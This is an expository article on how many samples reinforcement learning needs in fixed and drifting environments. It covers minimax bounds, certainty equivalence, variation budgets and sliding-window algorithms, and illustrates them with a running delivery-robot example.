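# How many samples reinforcement learning needs when the environment changes over time

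## What must the agent learn, and how is a change in the environment measured?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and looks for a way of behaving that earns as much reward as possible over time. This often takes a great deal of experience. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) point out in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* that the Go program AlphaGo and a robotic arm that OpenAI trained each needed nearly a thousand years of human-equivalent experience to perform well.

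Most theory on how much experience an agent needs assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. Under that assumption, the worst-case number of observations grows roughly as N/ε², where N is the number of situations the agent must learn about and ε is the allowed error. But many real environments change. Ornik and Topcu (2021), in *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of a rover on another planet, where temperatures swing over the day and wind reshapes the terrain. How much a change raises or lowers the number of observations needed depends on the kind of change, so each kind needs an exact definition.

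### The environment and the goal

For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with 100 locations and choose among 10 actions at each one, such as driving in some direction or waiting. Floors are slippery and people get in the way, so the same action does not always have the same result.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with S states (the robot's locations), A actions, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and a probability distribution P(·|s,a) over the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The robot has S × A = 1,000 state-action pairs, each with its own distribution over 100 possible next locations, which makes 100,000 probabilities in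 all.

The last ingredient is a discount factor γ, which sets how much future reward counts. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A robot that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1−γ) = 10. This total, called the effective horizon, is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead the robot has to look. Other papers use no discount and have the agent act in episodes of exactly H steps, where H has roughly the same role as 1/(1−γ).

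A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy, so for this robot every value lies between 0 and 10. Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a first and behaving in the best possible way afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

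Here the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. If the robot knew all the transition probabilities and rewards, it could solve this equation without any observations. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards from the start, so it only has to learn the transition probabilities. The action gap, g, is the difference between the Q* of the best action in a state and that of the next best. A large gap makes the best action easy to recognise even from a poor estimate.

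The robot does not need the exact optimum. Feng and colleagues call a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value in every state. With ε = 0.5, if the best policy is worth 8 from the loading bay, a policy worth 7.5 there is good enough, provided that it also comes within 0.5 everywhere else. (Work on episodes often asks for less, namely that the policy be within ε on average over the starting states.)

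### Two ways to score a learner

A sample is one observed transition, in which the robot was in s, took action a and ended up in s′. The easiest way to get samples is a generative model, an oracle that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. A good simulator of the building would serve as one. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* calls this "the most favorable data collection model", because the learner can try an action in any location without travelling there first. An online learner has to travel, and an offline learner has only a log of past transitions.

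The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of samples a learner needs to return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is a small allowed chance of failure. Theorists pair this number with a minimax lower bound, a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on at least one environment in a stated class. The bound applies to the worst environment in the class, so a particular building may be much easier to learn.

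Regret measures the reward that the agent loses while it is learning. In a fixed environment, it is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when the environment can change, there may be no single best policy to compare with. Dynamic regret therefore compares the agent with a sequence of policies, each the best for the environment at that time.

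In a fixed environment, a learner with low regret also yields a good policy. Chen and colleagues note that if we pick one of the policies used during learning uniformly at random, its expected shortfall equals the average regret per episode. If the robot's expected regret over 10,000 episodes is 1,000, the expected shortfall is 0.1. By Markov's inequality, the picked policy then falls short by 0.5 or more with probability at most 0.1/0.5, or one in five.

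This conversion breaks down when the environment changes. If someone rebuilds the corridors after episode 9,000, nine in ten of the candidate policies come from the old layout and may now be useless, even if the robot's dynamic regret was tiny throughout. A good final policy doesn't guarantee low regret either, since a learner that tries every action equally often may end up with an excellent policy but earn very little reward along the way. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate algorithm for each goal. The algorithm for low regret uses optimistic estimates of each action's value, which pushes it to try uncertain actions. The algorithm for choosing the final policy uses cautious estimates, since a mistake at that point can no longer be corrected.

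Sample complexity works best as a measure when the environment changes once and then stays fixed, because "ε-optimal" then refers to a single environment. If the environment keeps changing, a policy that is ε-optimal now can stop being so later, and dynamic regret is usually the more natural measure.

### The distance between two environments

Suppose the robot chooses "go north" at the loading bay, before and after someone waxes the floor.

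| Outcome | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the corridor | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Stays where it is | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Slides into the next bay | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Here that event is "does not reach the corridor", whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.3. Total variation is always half of ℓ1. It ranges from 0 to 1, and ℓ1 ranges from 0 to 2.

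If the values of the locations span at most 10 points, a shift of 0.3 in total variation can change the expected value of the next location by at most 0.3 × 10 = 3. The effect on the value of a whole policy can be larger, since the robot may visit the shifted pair many times.

The literature is careless about the factor of two between ℓ1 distance and total variation. Feng and colleagues call the ℓ1 distance "total variation". Wu and colleagues define their measure of change as an ℓ1 distance in the text but call it total variation in their summary of results. The factor doesn't affect how a bound grows with N or ε, but it matters when checking whether a given change is small enough for a theorem to apply.

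Feng and colleagues measure the distance between two environments as the largest ℓ1 change at any state-action pair, or the largest change in any reward if that is bigger. A distance of 0.6 means that no pair changed by more than 0.6, whether one pair changed or all 1,000 did.

### The forms a change can take

In the simplest case, the environment changes once. The agent has an old model, learned before the change or taken from a simulator, and now faces a new environment. Papers often call these the "source" and "target". β is an upper bound on the distance between the two at any pair. Wu and colleagues refine this with a separate bound for each pair, so the robot can distrust its old data about the waxed loading bay and still rely on what it knows about the carpeted offices.

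Sometimes a change affects only a few pairs. If a builder closes one corridor, perhaps 20 of the robot's 1,000 pairs change and the other 980 stay the same. The useful measures are then the number of changed pairs and the size of the smallest change among them, since a tiny change can take many more samples to detect than a large one. A separable shift is a change in which every pair either stays the same or changes by at least a stated minimum. Wu and colleagues object that real differences between old and new dynamics can be any size, including the small ones that this condition rules out. Their objection seems right for changes caused by wear or weather, but less so for changes like a locked door.

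Gradual drift has no "before" and "after" to compare, so it is measured as a rate v, the largest change in any pair's transition probabilities per sample taken. Ornik and Topcu use a similar measure, a known cap on how much each single probability can change in one time step. With 100 possible next locations, a cap of 0.001 on each probability still allows a total (ℓ1) change of up to 0.1 per step. They also explain why an agent cannot learn a drifting model to arbitrary accuracy. In a fixed environment, the robot can repeat an action until the observed frequencies settle on the true probabilities. Under drift, even if the robot knew every past probability exactly, it could only place the present one within an interval around its last value, and one new sample is not enough to locate it within that interval. If the probabilities at different times were unrelated, the robot would have only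 one action in which to learn about 1,000 pairs.

With abrupt switches, by contrast, the environment stays constant for a period, jumps at a time the agent may not know, and then stays constant again. Theorists call such an environment piecewise stationary and usually measure its change by the number of jumps, regardless of their size.

A variation budget B covers both gradual drift and sudden jumps. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) finds the largest ℓ1 change in transition probabilities at any state-action pair between consecutive time steps, then sums these changes over the whole learning period. It uses a separate budget for rewards. A drift of 0.0001 per step over 10,000 steps uses a budget of about 1, as does a single jump of 1. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) names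 covering both kinds of change as the measure's main advantage.

However, very different histories can get the same number, and similar histories can get very different numbers. Suppose all 1,000 of the robot's pairs shift by 0.2. If they shift at the same step, the budget is 0.2, because only the largest change at each step counts. If they shift one after another, the budget is 200, even though the robot ends up in the same new environment. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) gives a finer description. It treats the changing environment as a path and separates the path's total length from changes in its speed and from sudden kinks. Most theory on continual change still uses budgets or numbers of switches.

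### Two meanings of "non-stationary"

The term "non-stationary MDP" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the environment drifts or jumps, as described above, or that the transition probabilities differ between the steps of an episode but follow the same schedule in every episode. Chen and colleagues use the second meaning for their finite-horizon MDPs, as do Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*.

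Suppose the robot makes rounds of H = 10 steps, and on every round the main corridor is crowded at step 3 and empty at step 7. The environment does not drift, because this pattern repeats every round, but the robot must learn a distribution for each combination of state, action and step, which makes 10,000 distributions instead of 1,000. Adding the step number to the state gives an ordinary fixed MDP. Real drift can formally be handled the same way, by adding the date to the state, but then no state ever recurs, so the robot can never sample one twice.

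Learning the extra unknowns takes more episodes. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that finding an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case when the probabilities depend on the step, and H²SA/ε² when they do not. For H = 10, that is ten times as many episodes, even though the environment has not changed. In their hard example, the agent chooses when to leave a waiting state, walks down a tree of states to one of its end points and picks an action there. Exactly one combination of departure time, end point and action slightly raises the chance of reaching the only state that gives a reward. The agent has about H × S × A combinations to tell apart, so the problem is like finding the one slot machine among that many that pays slightly better than the rest.

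The two meanings can also occur together. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) indexes each set of transition probabilities by both the episode and the step within it. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines its variation budget by comparing each step with the same step of the next episode, and doesn't limit differences between steps of one episode. By that measure, the robot's crowded corridor has zero variation. From here on, "drift" and "change" refer only to differences that do not repeat in every episode.

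The letter N also has different meanings in different papers. Jamieson uses it for the number of samples drawn from each state-action pair, as do Chen and colleagues. Feng and colleagues use it for the number of actions that still look nearly optimal in the old model, and elsewhere it can stand for the number of candidate models. Below, N always means the number of state-action pairs, S × A, which is 1,000 for the robot.

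## Where does the bound of N/ε² come from in a fixed environment?

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how many samples a learner needs to estimate Q*, the value of every action in every state, when it can draw transitions for any pair it likes. Up to a constant factor, the answer is

N log(N/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

They proved that this many samples are enough, and proved a lower bound of the same order that holds for every learner. A year later, *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) showed that the same number of samples also yields an ε-optimal policy, but only if ε is small enough. The shorthand N/ε² omits the bound's horizon and logarithmic factors.

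For the robot, 1/(1−γ)³ is 1,000 and 1/ε² is 4. Without the logarithm, that makes 4,000 samples for each of the 1,000 pairs, or 4 million in total. Azar and colleagues report that the best previous lower bound grew with 1/(1−γ)² and that the best previous guarantee for a policy grew with 1/(1−γ)⁶. For the robot, those earlier results put the number of samples needed between 400,000 and 4 billion.

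The number of samples is proportional to the number of pairs, so a building with twice as many locations takes twice as many samples. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of samples. Doubling the horizon, from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.95, multiplies it by eight, partly because values then run up to 20 instead of 10, which makes an error of 0.5 a smaller fraction of the maximum value. If the allowed error stays at 5% of the maximum, doubling the horizon only doubles the number of samples. The logarithm has the least effect. Cutting the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the total by less than a quarter.

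### Why no learner can manage with fewer

The lower bound starts from the problem of telling two coins apart. Suppose we have one of two coins, which land heads with probability p and p + x, and we have to find out which one it is by flipping it. After n flips, the fraction of heads typically differs from the true probability by about √(p(1−p)/n). We can tell the coins apart once this error is smaller than x, which takes about p(1−p)/x² flips. If p = 0.5, that is 100 flips for x = 0.05 and 400 for x = 0.025.

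No method of analyzing the flips can avoid this. Chen and colleagues prove it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a sample gives for one hypothesis over another. Each flip adds at most x²/(p(1−p)) to the total divergence. If the total is below about 1, any test will be wrong at least a tenth of the time for one of the two coins.

The next step is to put the coin into an environment where the robot loses ε in value if it confuses the two. The obvious way is to let a single flip decide everything, so the robot earns the full 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. A value difference of 0.5 then corresponds to x = 0.05, or in general x = (1−γ)ε, and the number of flips needed grows with 1/((1−γ)²ε²). Earlier lower bounds gave this rate, using one-off choices much like this one.

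Azar and colleagues found a harder environment by adding states that mostly lead back to themselves. Imagine a spot where the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, but where it also risks getting stuck in a door for good, after which it earns nothing. It stays free with probability p at each step. The value V of being there satisfies V = 1 + γpV, so

V = 1/(1−γp)

The spot is worth 5.26 when p = 0.9 and 5.76 when p = 0.9183. A difference of less than 0.02 in p changes the value by 0.5 because the robot runs the same risk at every step. Telling these two probabilities apart takes about 270 flips, compared with 100 for the one-off coin.

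The general formula shows where the powers come from. The slope of 1/(1−γp) as p changes is γ/(1−γp)², which is on the order of 1/(1−γ)² when p is close to γ. A value difference of ε therefore corresponds to a difference in probability of about x = (1−γ)²ε. If we put this into p(1−p)/x², with 1−p about equal to 1−γ, we get

(1−γ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1 / ((1−γ)³ε²)

So the self-loop costs four powers of the horizon, and one of them comes back because a nearly certain outcome varies less than a fair coin. (The formula gives 4,000 for the robot where the direct calculation gave 270, since it drops a constant of about 1/16.)

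The last step brings in N. In the construction by Azar and colleagues, each action in each ordinary state leads to its own self-looping state, which is treated as a separate coin. If flips at one pair give no information about any other, the learner needs the full number of flips at each pair. It also has to be right at all of them. A learner that is 99% reliable at each of 1,000 independent pairs gets all of them right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The failure probability at each pair therefore has to fall to about δ/N, which is where the log(N/δ) comes from.

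This last step is the weak point of the 2013 proof. Zurek and Chen (2026) point out in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that the proof's environments share one parameter across pairs, so samples from one pair carry information about the others. They also note that when the learner chooses where to sample next based on earlier results, the number of samples at each pair can create dependence between the errors.

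Their replacement hides a single good action. Every ordinary state has one safe action, and the other actions are ordinary ones that are slightly worse, except for one hidden action in one state that is slightly better than the safe one. With numbers that suit the robot, a safe action keeps it from getting stuck with probability 0.925, an ordinary one with 0.90 and the hidden one with 0.95. Their values are 5.97, 5.26 and 6.90. The robot loses 0.93 if it misses the hidden action, and 0.71 if it picks an ordinary action elsewhere, hoping it is the hidden one. Both losses exceed 0.5, so to get an ε-optimal policy the learner has to find the hidden state-action pair among 99 × 9 = 891 candidates (one of the 100 states is the dead end, and the safe actions don't count).

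This proves the full bound, including the log(N/δ) factor, for learners that fix in advance how often they will sample each pair. For learners that adapt as they go, the lower bounds that Zurek and Chen list have a factor of log(1/δ) instead. Both cases share the factor that matters here, N/((1−γ)³ε²).

A robot that has to walk around the building can't beat the bound either, because a learner with a generative model could use the model to simulate walking.

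### A method that needs no more

A simple method matches the bound. It samples every pair n times, uses the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. The method is called certainty equivalence (some papers call it the "plug-in" approach) because it treats the estimates as exact. Planning takes computation but no further samples.

A naive analysis does not show that 4,000 samples per pair are enough for this. Each pair has 100 possible next locations, so there are only about 40 samples per location, and the estimated distribution will be rough. The typical ℓ1 error for a distribution over S outcomes is about √(S/n), which here is 0.16. The naive analysis multiplies this by the largest possible value, 10, and by the roughly ten steps over which errors build up. This gives an error bound of 16, even though no value can exceed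 10. To get the bound down to 0.5 this way, the robot would need S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair, or 4 million, a thousand times as many.

A factor of S = 100 in this excess comes from estimating the whole distribution of the next location, which planning doesn't need. The Bellman equation uses the probabilities only to compute the average value of the next location, which is a single number. If we average n random draws of a quantity between 0 and 10, the error is at most about 10/√n, however many locations there are.

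The remaining factor of 10 comes from treating every step as if it were as random as possible. Azar and colleagues show that the variance of the total reward satisfies an equation of the same form as the Bellman equation, with the variance at each step in place of the reward. The discounted one-step variances along the robot's path therefore add up to the variance of its total reward, which cannot exceed 10² = 100. Over ten steps, the standard deviations then add up to at most √(10 × 100), or about 32, rather than the 10 × 10 = 100 used in the naive analysis. With 4,000 samples per pair, the error is about 32/√4,000 = 0.5, as required.

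The argument about averages applies to the true optimal values, which do not depend on the samples, but the robot's final policy does depend on them. The planner picks whichever actions look best in the estimated model, and these tend to be actions whose samples happened to come out well. This difficulty took more than a decade to resolve completely. Azar and colleagues used the ℓ1 distance for this part of the error, which made the minimum sample size depend on S again, at about S/(1−γ)² per pair. For the robot that is 10,000, more than the 4,000 given by the main formula. Their guarantee for policies therefore only covers values of ε up to roughly √(1/((1−γ)S)), which is 0.32 for the robot and below its target of 0.5.

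Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, removed most of this restriction. Their trick, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is to copy the estimated model for each state s and make s a dead end with a fixed value in that copy. The values in the copy do not depend on any samples taken at s, so the simple argument about averages works again. If the fixed value equals the estimated value of s, the copy has the same values as the original. The estimated value isn't known in advance, so the proof uses a fine grid of fixed values and shows that one is close enough. This extended the range of ε to √(1/(1−γ)), or 3.2 for the robot. Later work covered the whole range up to 1/(1−γ), first by adding small random changes to the rewards and then without them, but with extra logarithmic factors.

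### The 2025 and 2026 results

Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) reach a similar guarantee by a different argument in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*. Suppose we take one sample for each pair at each time step and treat it as what always happens there. This gives a small deterministic environment, which they call a "world", where every policy has a definite payoff. A policy's payoff in a single world is a very unreliable estimate of its true payoff. But n samples per pair can be combined into a huge number of worlds, and planning in the estimated model amounts to choosing the policy with the best average payoff over them.

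The idea comes from the trajectory tree method, an older planning technique that averages over independently sampled trees of possible futures. Here many of the worlds share samples, so the proof needs a version of Hoeffding's inequality for averages that allows for dependence. When the same transition probabilities apply at every step, some worlds also use one sample at several time steps, which biases their payoffs, but these worlds make up only a small share of the total.

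The proof is much simpler than the variance argument, and it only requires the total reward to stay within known limits, while individual rewards can be as large as they like. The price is a looser bound. Up to logarithms in ε and the horizon, it is

N/((1−γ)³ε²) × (log(1/δ) + Nε)

This matches the lower bound when δ is so small that log(1/δ) exceeds Nε. For the robot, Nε is 500, so δ would have to be below e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 billion samples instead of 4 million. I therefore value this result more for explaining why certainty equivalence works than for the sample sizes it gives.

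Zurek and Chen closed the remaining gap in 2026. They keep the copies with a dead end at s but drop the grid of rewards assigned to it. For each pair, they define a quantity that measures how far a given reward is from satisfying the Bellman equation at s, and they show that this quantity always increases with the reward. Bounding it at one reward that is too low and another that is too high therefore bounds it everywhere in between. Two well-chosen rewards can then replace the whole grid, which removes the logarithmic factors that came from the grid's size. Certainty equivalence then needs on the order of N log(N/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), which matches their lower bound for learners that fix their sampling in advance.

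The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant, and the constants are enormous. For this robot, the lower-bound theorem only covers errors up to about 0.19, so this example uses an allowed error of 0.1, with δ = 0.05. The formula without constants or logarithms gives 100 million samples, while the two theorems prove that 1.7 trillion are enough and about 11,000 are necessary. The robot's 4 million is therefore not an estimate of how many samples an engineer would need. The formula is much more reliable for comparisons, such as how the number of samples changes if only 20 of the 1,000 pairs are unknown.

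### The same bound for episodes

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues count episodes of H samples each, so their lower bounds must be multiplied by H for comparison. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, the resulting bound is H³SA/ε² steps. With H = 10, that is again 4 million steps for the robot, or 400,000 episodes.

If the probabilities may differ from step to step, the bound rises to H⁴SA/ε², or 40 million steps, because the robot has to learn SAH combinations of state, action and step instead of SA pairs of state and action. Chen and colleagues show that about H³/ε² samples are enough for each combination, just as 1/((1−γ)³ε²) are enough for each pair in the discounted case.

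The proof is easier when the environment changes over time, even though the problem is harder. The planner works backwards from the last step, so its plan for steps 4 to 10 depends only on samples from those steps. The samples for step 3 are therefore independent of that plan, and the proof doesn't require copies with dead ends.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove a bound for step-dependent probabilities in which the term containing log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability, grows only with H³. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. The H⁴ factor is in a separate term that does not depend on δ. Reducing the failure probability therefore takes fewer extra samples than the H⁴ formula suggests, although for an environment as large as the robot's, the difference is again noticeable only at extremely small δ.

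### What the bound takes for granted

These results all assume that the environment stays the same while the learner samples it. The N/ε² bound depends on four other assumptions.

- The learner has no prior knowledge that favours one pair over another. This is a weaker condition than complete ignorance. In the environments that Zurek and Chen use, the learner may know the layout, the rewards and all three probabilities, and the bound still holds, because the one thing it doesn't know is which of the 891 pairs hides the better action. An old model helps only if it narrows down that kind of uncertainty.

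- The unknowns at different pairs are independent. In a real building, one wet patch may affect a whole corridor, and a few samples at one end would then tell the robot something about the other end. The flaw in the 2013 proof shows how much depends on this premise: once the pairs share a parameter, the step that multiplies the cost by N no longer follows.

- The bound is for the worst case over all MDPs with N pairs. The hard environments contain traps from which the robot never escapes, so that one bad step can cost it nearly everything. Many buildings are more forgiving. Zurek and Chen also prove a version in which the largest difference between the optimal values of any two states replaces one factor of the horizon. If no location is worth more than 2 points more than any other, the robot needs about 800 samples per pair instead of 4,000.

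- The learner has to detect a difference as small as ε. In the hard environments, the action gap g is itself on the order of ε, so a coarser estimate would not do, as it might where the gap is large.

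## What does it cost to follow an environment that moves while it is being sampled?

If the floors wear and the foot traffic shifts while the robot is sampling, its oldest samples no longer describe the building accurately. The robot can discard them, but its estimates then become noisier because they use fewer samples. Even the best choice of how much old data to keep leaves some error that further sampling cannot remove.

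### The best window

Suppose the transition probabilities of every state-action pair can drift by up to v in ℓ1 distance each time the robot takes a sample. The robot uses a generative model to sample all pairs equally often, and bases its estimates on only the latest W samples, called its window.

The first source of error is random noise. In a fixed environment, reaching an error of ε takes about N/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, so W samples leave an error of about √(N/((1−γ)³W)). For the robot, this error is about 1,000/√W.

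The second source of error is staleness. The oldest sample in the window is W samples old, and the distribution it came from may have moved by vW since. That can change the expected value of the next location by about vW/(1−γ), and the effect adds up over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. The resulting error is therefore at most about vW/(1−γ)², or 100vW for the robot. *Tracking Drift* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for agents that always choose with some randomness. Under that bound, with fixed rewards, the robot's optimal action values change by at most 90 times the ℓ1 change in the distribution.

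The total is

error ≈ √(N/((1−γ)³W)) + vW/(1−γ)²

A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the noise is exactly twice the staleness, which happens at W = (N(1−γ))^(1/3) / (2v)^(2/3). The error is then

error ≈ 1.9 × (Nv)^(1/3) / (1−γ)^(5/3)

W no longer appears in this formula. At a given drift rate, the robot cannot lower the error bound by sampling for longer.

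To get the error down to 0.5, the robot needs v to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sample and a window of about 9 million samples. Noise then contributes 0.33 and staleness 0.17. In a fixed building, 4 million samples would be enough. The other 5 million offset the staleness by reducing the noise.

That drift is extremely slow. If the robot takes one sample per second, it takes 104 days to fill its window. Waxing the floor of the loading bay changed one action's outcomes by 0.6 in ℓ1 distance. At the tolerated rate, a change of that size would take about a century. If it happened over a week, v would be about 10⁻⁶, and the bound would be almost as large as the highest possible value, 10.

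| Drift per sample, v | Best window | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 million | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 million | 0.88 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 630,000 | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 136,000 | 4.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 29,000 | 8.8 |

Solving for v limits the building's drift rate to about ε³(1−γ)⁵/(7N). Halving the allowed error ε lowers this limit by a factor of eight, doubling the horizon 1/(1−γ) lowers it by a factor of 32, and doubling the number of pairs N halves it.

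Since v is the drift per sample, sampling faster reduces the error. When ten robots share their experience, the environment drifts a tenth as much between samples as it does with one robot, which cuts the error by a factor of about 2.2.

This illustrative calculation from upper bounds uses the noise formula from the fixed case, drops constants, and assumes that the drift at every pair always pushes the values in the worst direction. The table shows what this argument can guarantee. A real robot may do much better, because drift that wanders back and forth partly cancels out, and a robot that can predict the drift can correct for it. Only a lower bound can show that every method has an error floor.

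### Why no method avoids the floor

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, prove such a bound using an environment with two states at its core. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. At each step in the good state, it falls into the bad one with probability p. In the bad state, one good action leads back with probability p + x, and every other action does so with probability p. At regular intervals, the environment switches to a new good action, drawn at random. Nothing the agent has learned about the old one helps it find the new one, even if it knows exactly when the switches happen.

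Take p = 0.1, x = 0.02 and 1,000 actions. An agent that knows the good action spends 54.5% of its time in the good state, while one that always picks ordinary actions spends 50% there, so not knowing the good action loses the agent about 0.045 per step. Telling the good action from an ordinary one takes about p(1−p)/x² = 225 tries, by the coin calculation for a fixed environment. Suppose the good action changes every 250,000 steps. The agent spends about half of these steps in the bad state, so it can try each action only about 125 times before the next switch. It keeps losing much of the 0.045 at every step for as long as the switches continue, even though each switch moves a distribution by only 2x = 0.04 and the average drift is just 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per step.

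The cube root comes from the same arithmetic. An advantage of x stays undetected for a number of steps proportional to N/x², and each switch adds 2x to the total change, so the drift per step is proportional to x³/N. Two of the three powers of x come from the difficulty of detecting small differences, as in N/ε², and the third comes from the size of the change. At a drift rate of v, an advantage proportional to (Nv)^(1/3) can therefore stay undetected.

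For episodes of H steps, T steps in total and a variation budget of B, Mao and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a dynamic regret of at least order

(SAB)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3)

on some environment. With no switches, their construction gives H√(SAT) instead. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

Although T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the agent's average loss can vanish only if the environment changes less and less over time. Under steady drift, B = vT, and the bound becomes (SAv)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T, so the average loss per step never falls below a fixed level. In *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) also redraw the environment at intervals, but for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are a linear function of d known features of each state-action pair. They likewise conclude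 that no algorithm can keep its regret growing more slowly than T on every environment whose total variation grows in proportion to T.

Mao and colleagues also give a version of the bound for an agent that acts without episodes or discounting. It replaces H with the diameter D, the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Dividing this bound by T gives a loss per step of order (Nv)^(1/3) D^(2/3). The window calculation gives the loss over a horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, so its loss per step is (Nv)^(1/3)/(1−γ)^(2/3). The two expressions match if D replaces 1/(1−γ).

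This comparison is informal, since one result is about regret and the other is about the accuracy of a policy learned from freely chosen samples. But choosing samples freely would not help a learner in the hard environment, because the good action changes before the learner could collect enough samples to find it. A more serious difference is that the constant in the proof is roughly a thousandth, so the proved floor is far below 0.5 at the drift rates in the table. The theorem shows how the floor grows with N and v, but not how high it is for this robot.

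Drift can cause substantial regret even without noise. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) constructs a family of single-state environments with A actions, no randomness in the rewards, and a variation of at most B, in which the expected regret is at least B√(AT)/80. A single try reveals an action's current reward exactly, but the agent has to keep trying actions that used to be bad in case one of them has improved.

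### The same cube root in classification

Drift also limits how low the error can go in simpler learning problems. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that sort examples into two classes with a straight boundary while the correct boundary moves. The distribution of examples changes by at most Δ in total variation from one example to the next. The paper's algorithm learns from blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) examples and has an error of order Δ^(1/3) on top of the noise in the labels. If Δ is one in a million, the blocks contain about 10,000 examples and the extra error is about 0.01, leaving out logarithms and a factor for how clearly the two classes are separated.

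The exponent depends on how quickly more data reduces the error. When an adversary can corrupt the labels, the error from limited data falls as 1/√W. Balancing that against a staleness of ΔW gives Δ^(1/3), which earlier work had shown to be optimal. When every label is correct, the error falls as 1/W, and the balance gives Δ^(1/2), or about 0.001 in the example.

Ma and colleagues study an intermediate case, where each label is wrong with some probability below one half. They prove that Δ^(1/2) is possible in principle, but give evidence that algorithms with a practical running time can do no better than Δ^(1/3). The evidence relies on an unproved conjecture about a broad class of algorithms. Worst-case reinforcement learning is one of the slow cases, since its error falls as 1/√W.

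### Sliding windows

*A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (Gajane, Ortner and Auer, 2018) presents a complete algorithm based on the window, SW-UCRL, for piecewise stationary environments with l jumps. The agent has no generative model, so it must explore and earn rewards at the same time.

1. The agent counts what happened at each pair during the last W steps.
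2. It considers every MDP that is statistically compatible with those counts.
3. It picks the one that promises the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. This optimism makes it explore.
4. It goes back to the first step once it has visited some pair as often under the current policy as in the W steps before it adopted that policy.

With probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most about

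2lW + 66 × (T/√W) × DS√(A log(T/δ))

The first term is the regret from stale samples, which can mislead the agent for at most two windows after each jump. The second is the regret from noise, which is of order √W in each of the T/W windows when the agent learns from W samples. The best W grows as (T/l)^(2/3), which gives regret of order l^(1/3) T^(2/3) D^(2/3) S^(2/3) A^(1/3), ignoring logarithms.

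Gajane and colleagues convert this into a number of steps. The average regret per step is at most ε once T reaches the order of lD²S²A/ε³. In their abstract, they describe the result as a bound on the number of suboptimal steps, but it only limits the average regret, so an agent could satisfy it while acting slightly suboptimally at every step.

An agent that restarted exactly at each jump would solve about l fixed problems in turn, and by the same reasoning would need lD²S²A/ε² steps. The sliding window takes longer by a factor of 1/ε, which is 20 for a loss of 0.05 per step, because its length is fixed regardless of when the jumps occur.

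The formula for the best window has little practical use at this scale. If the robot expects one jump and sets δ = 0.05, the recommended window is longer than the whole run unless the run lasts more than about 77 billion steps. An engineer would do better to choose the window by experiment.

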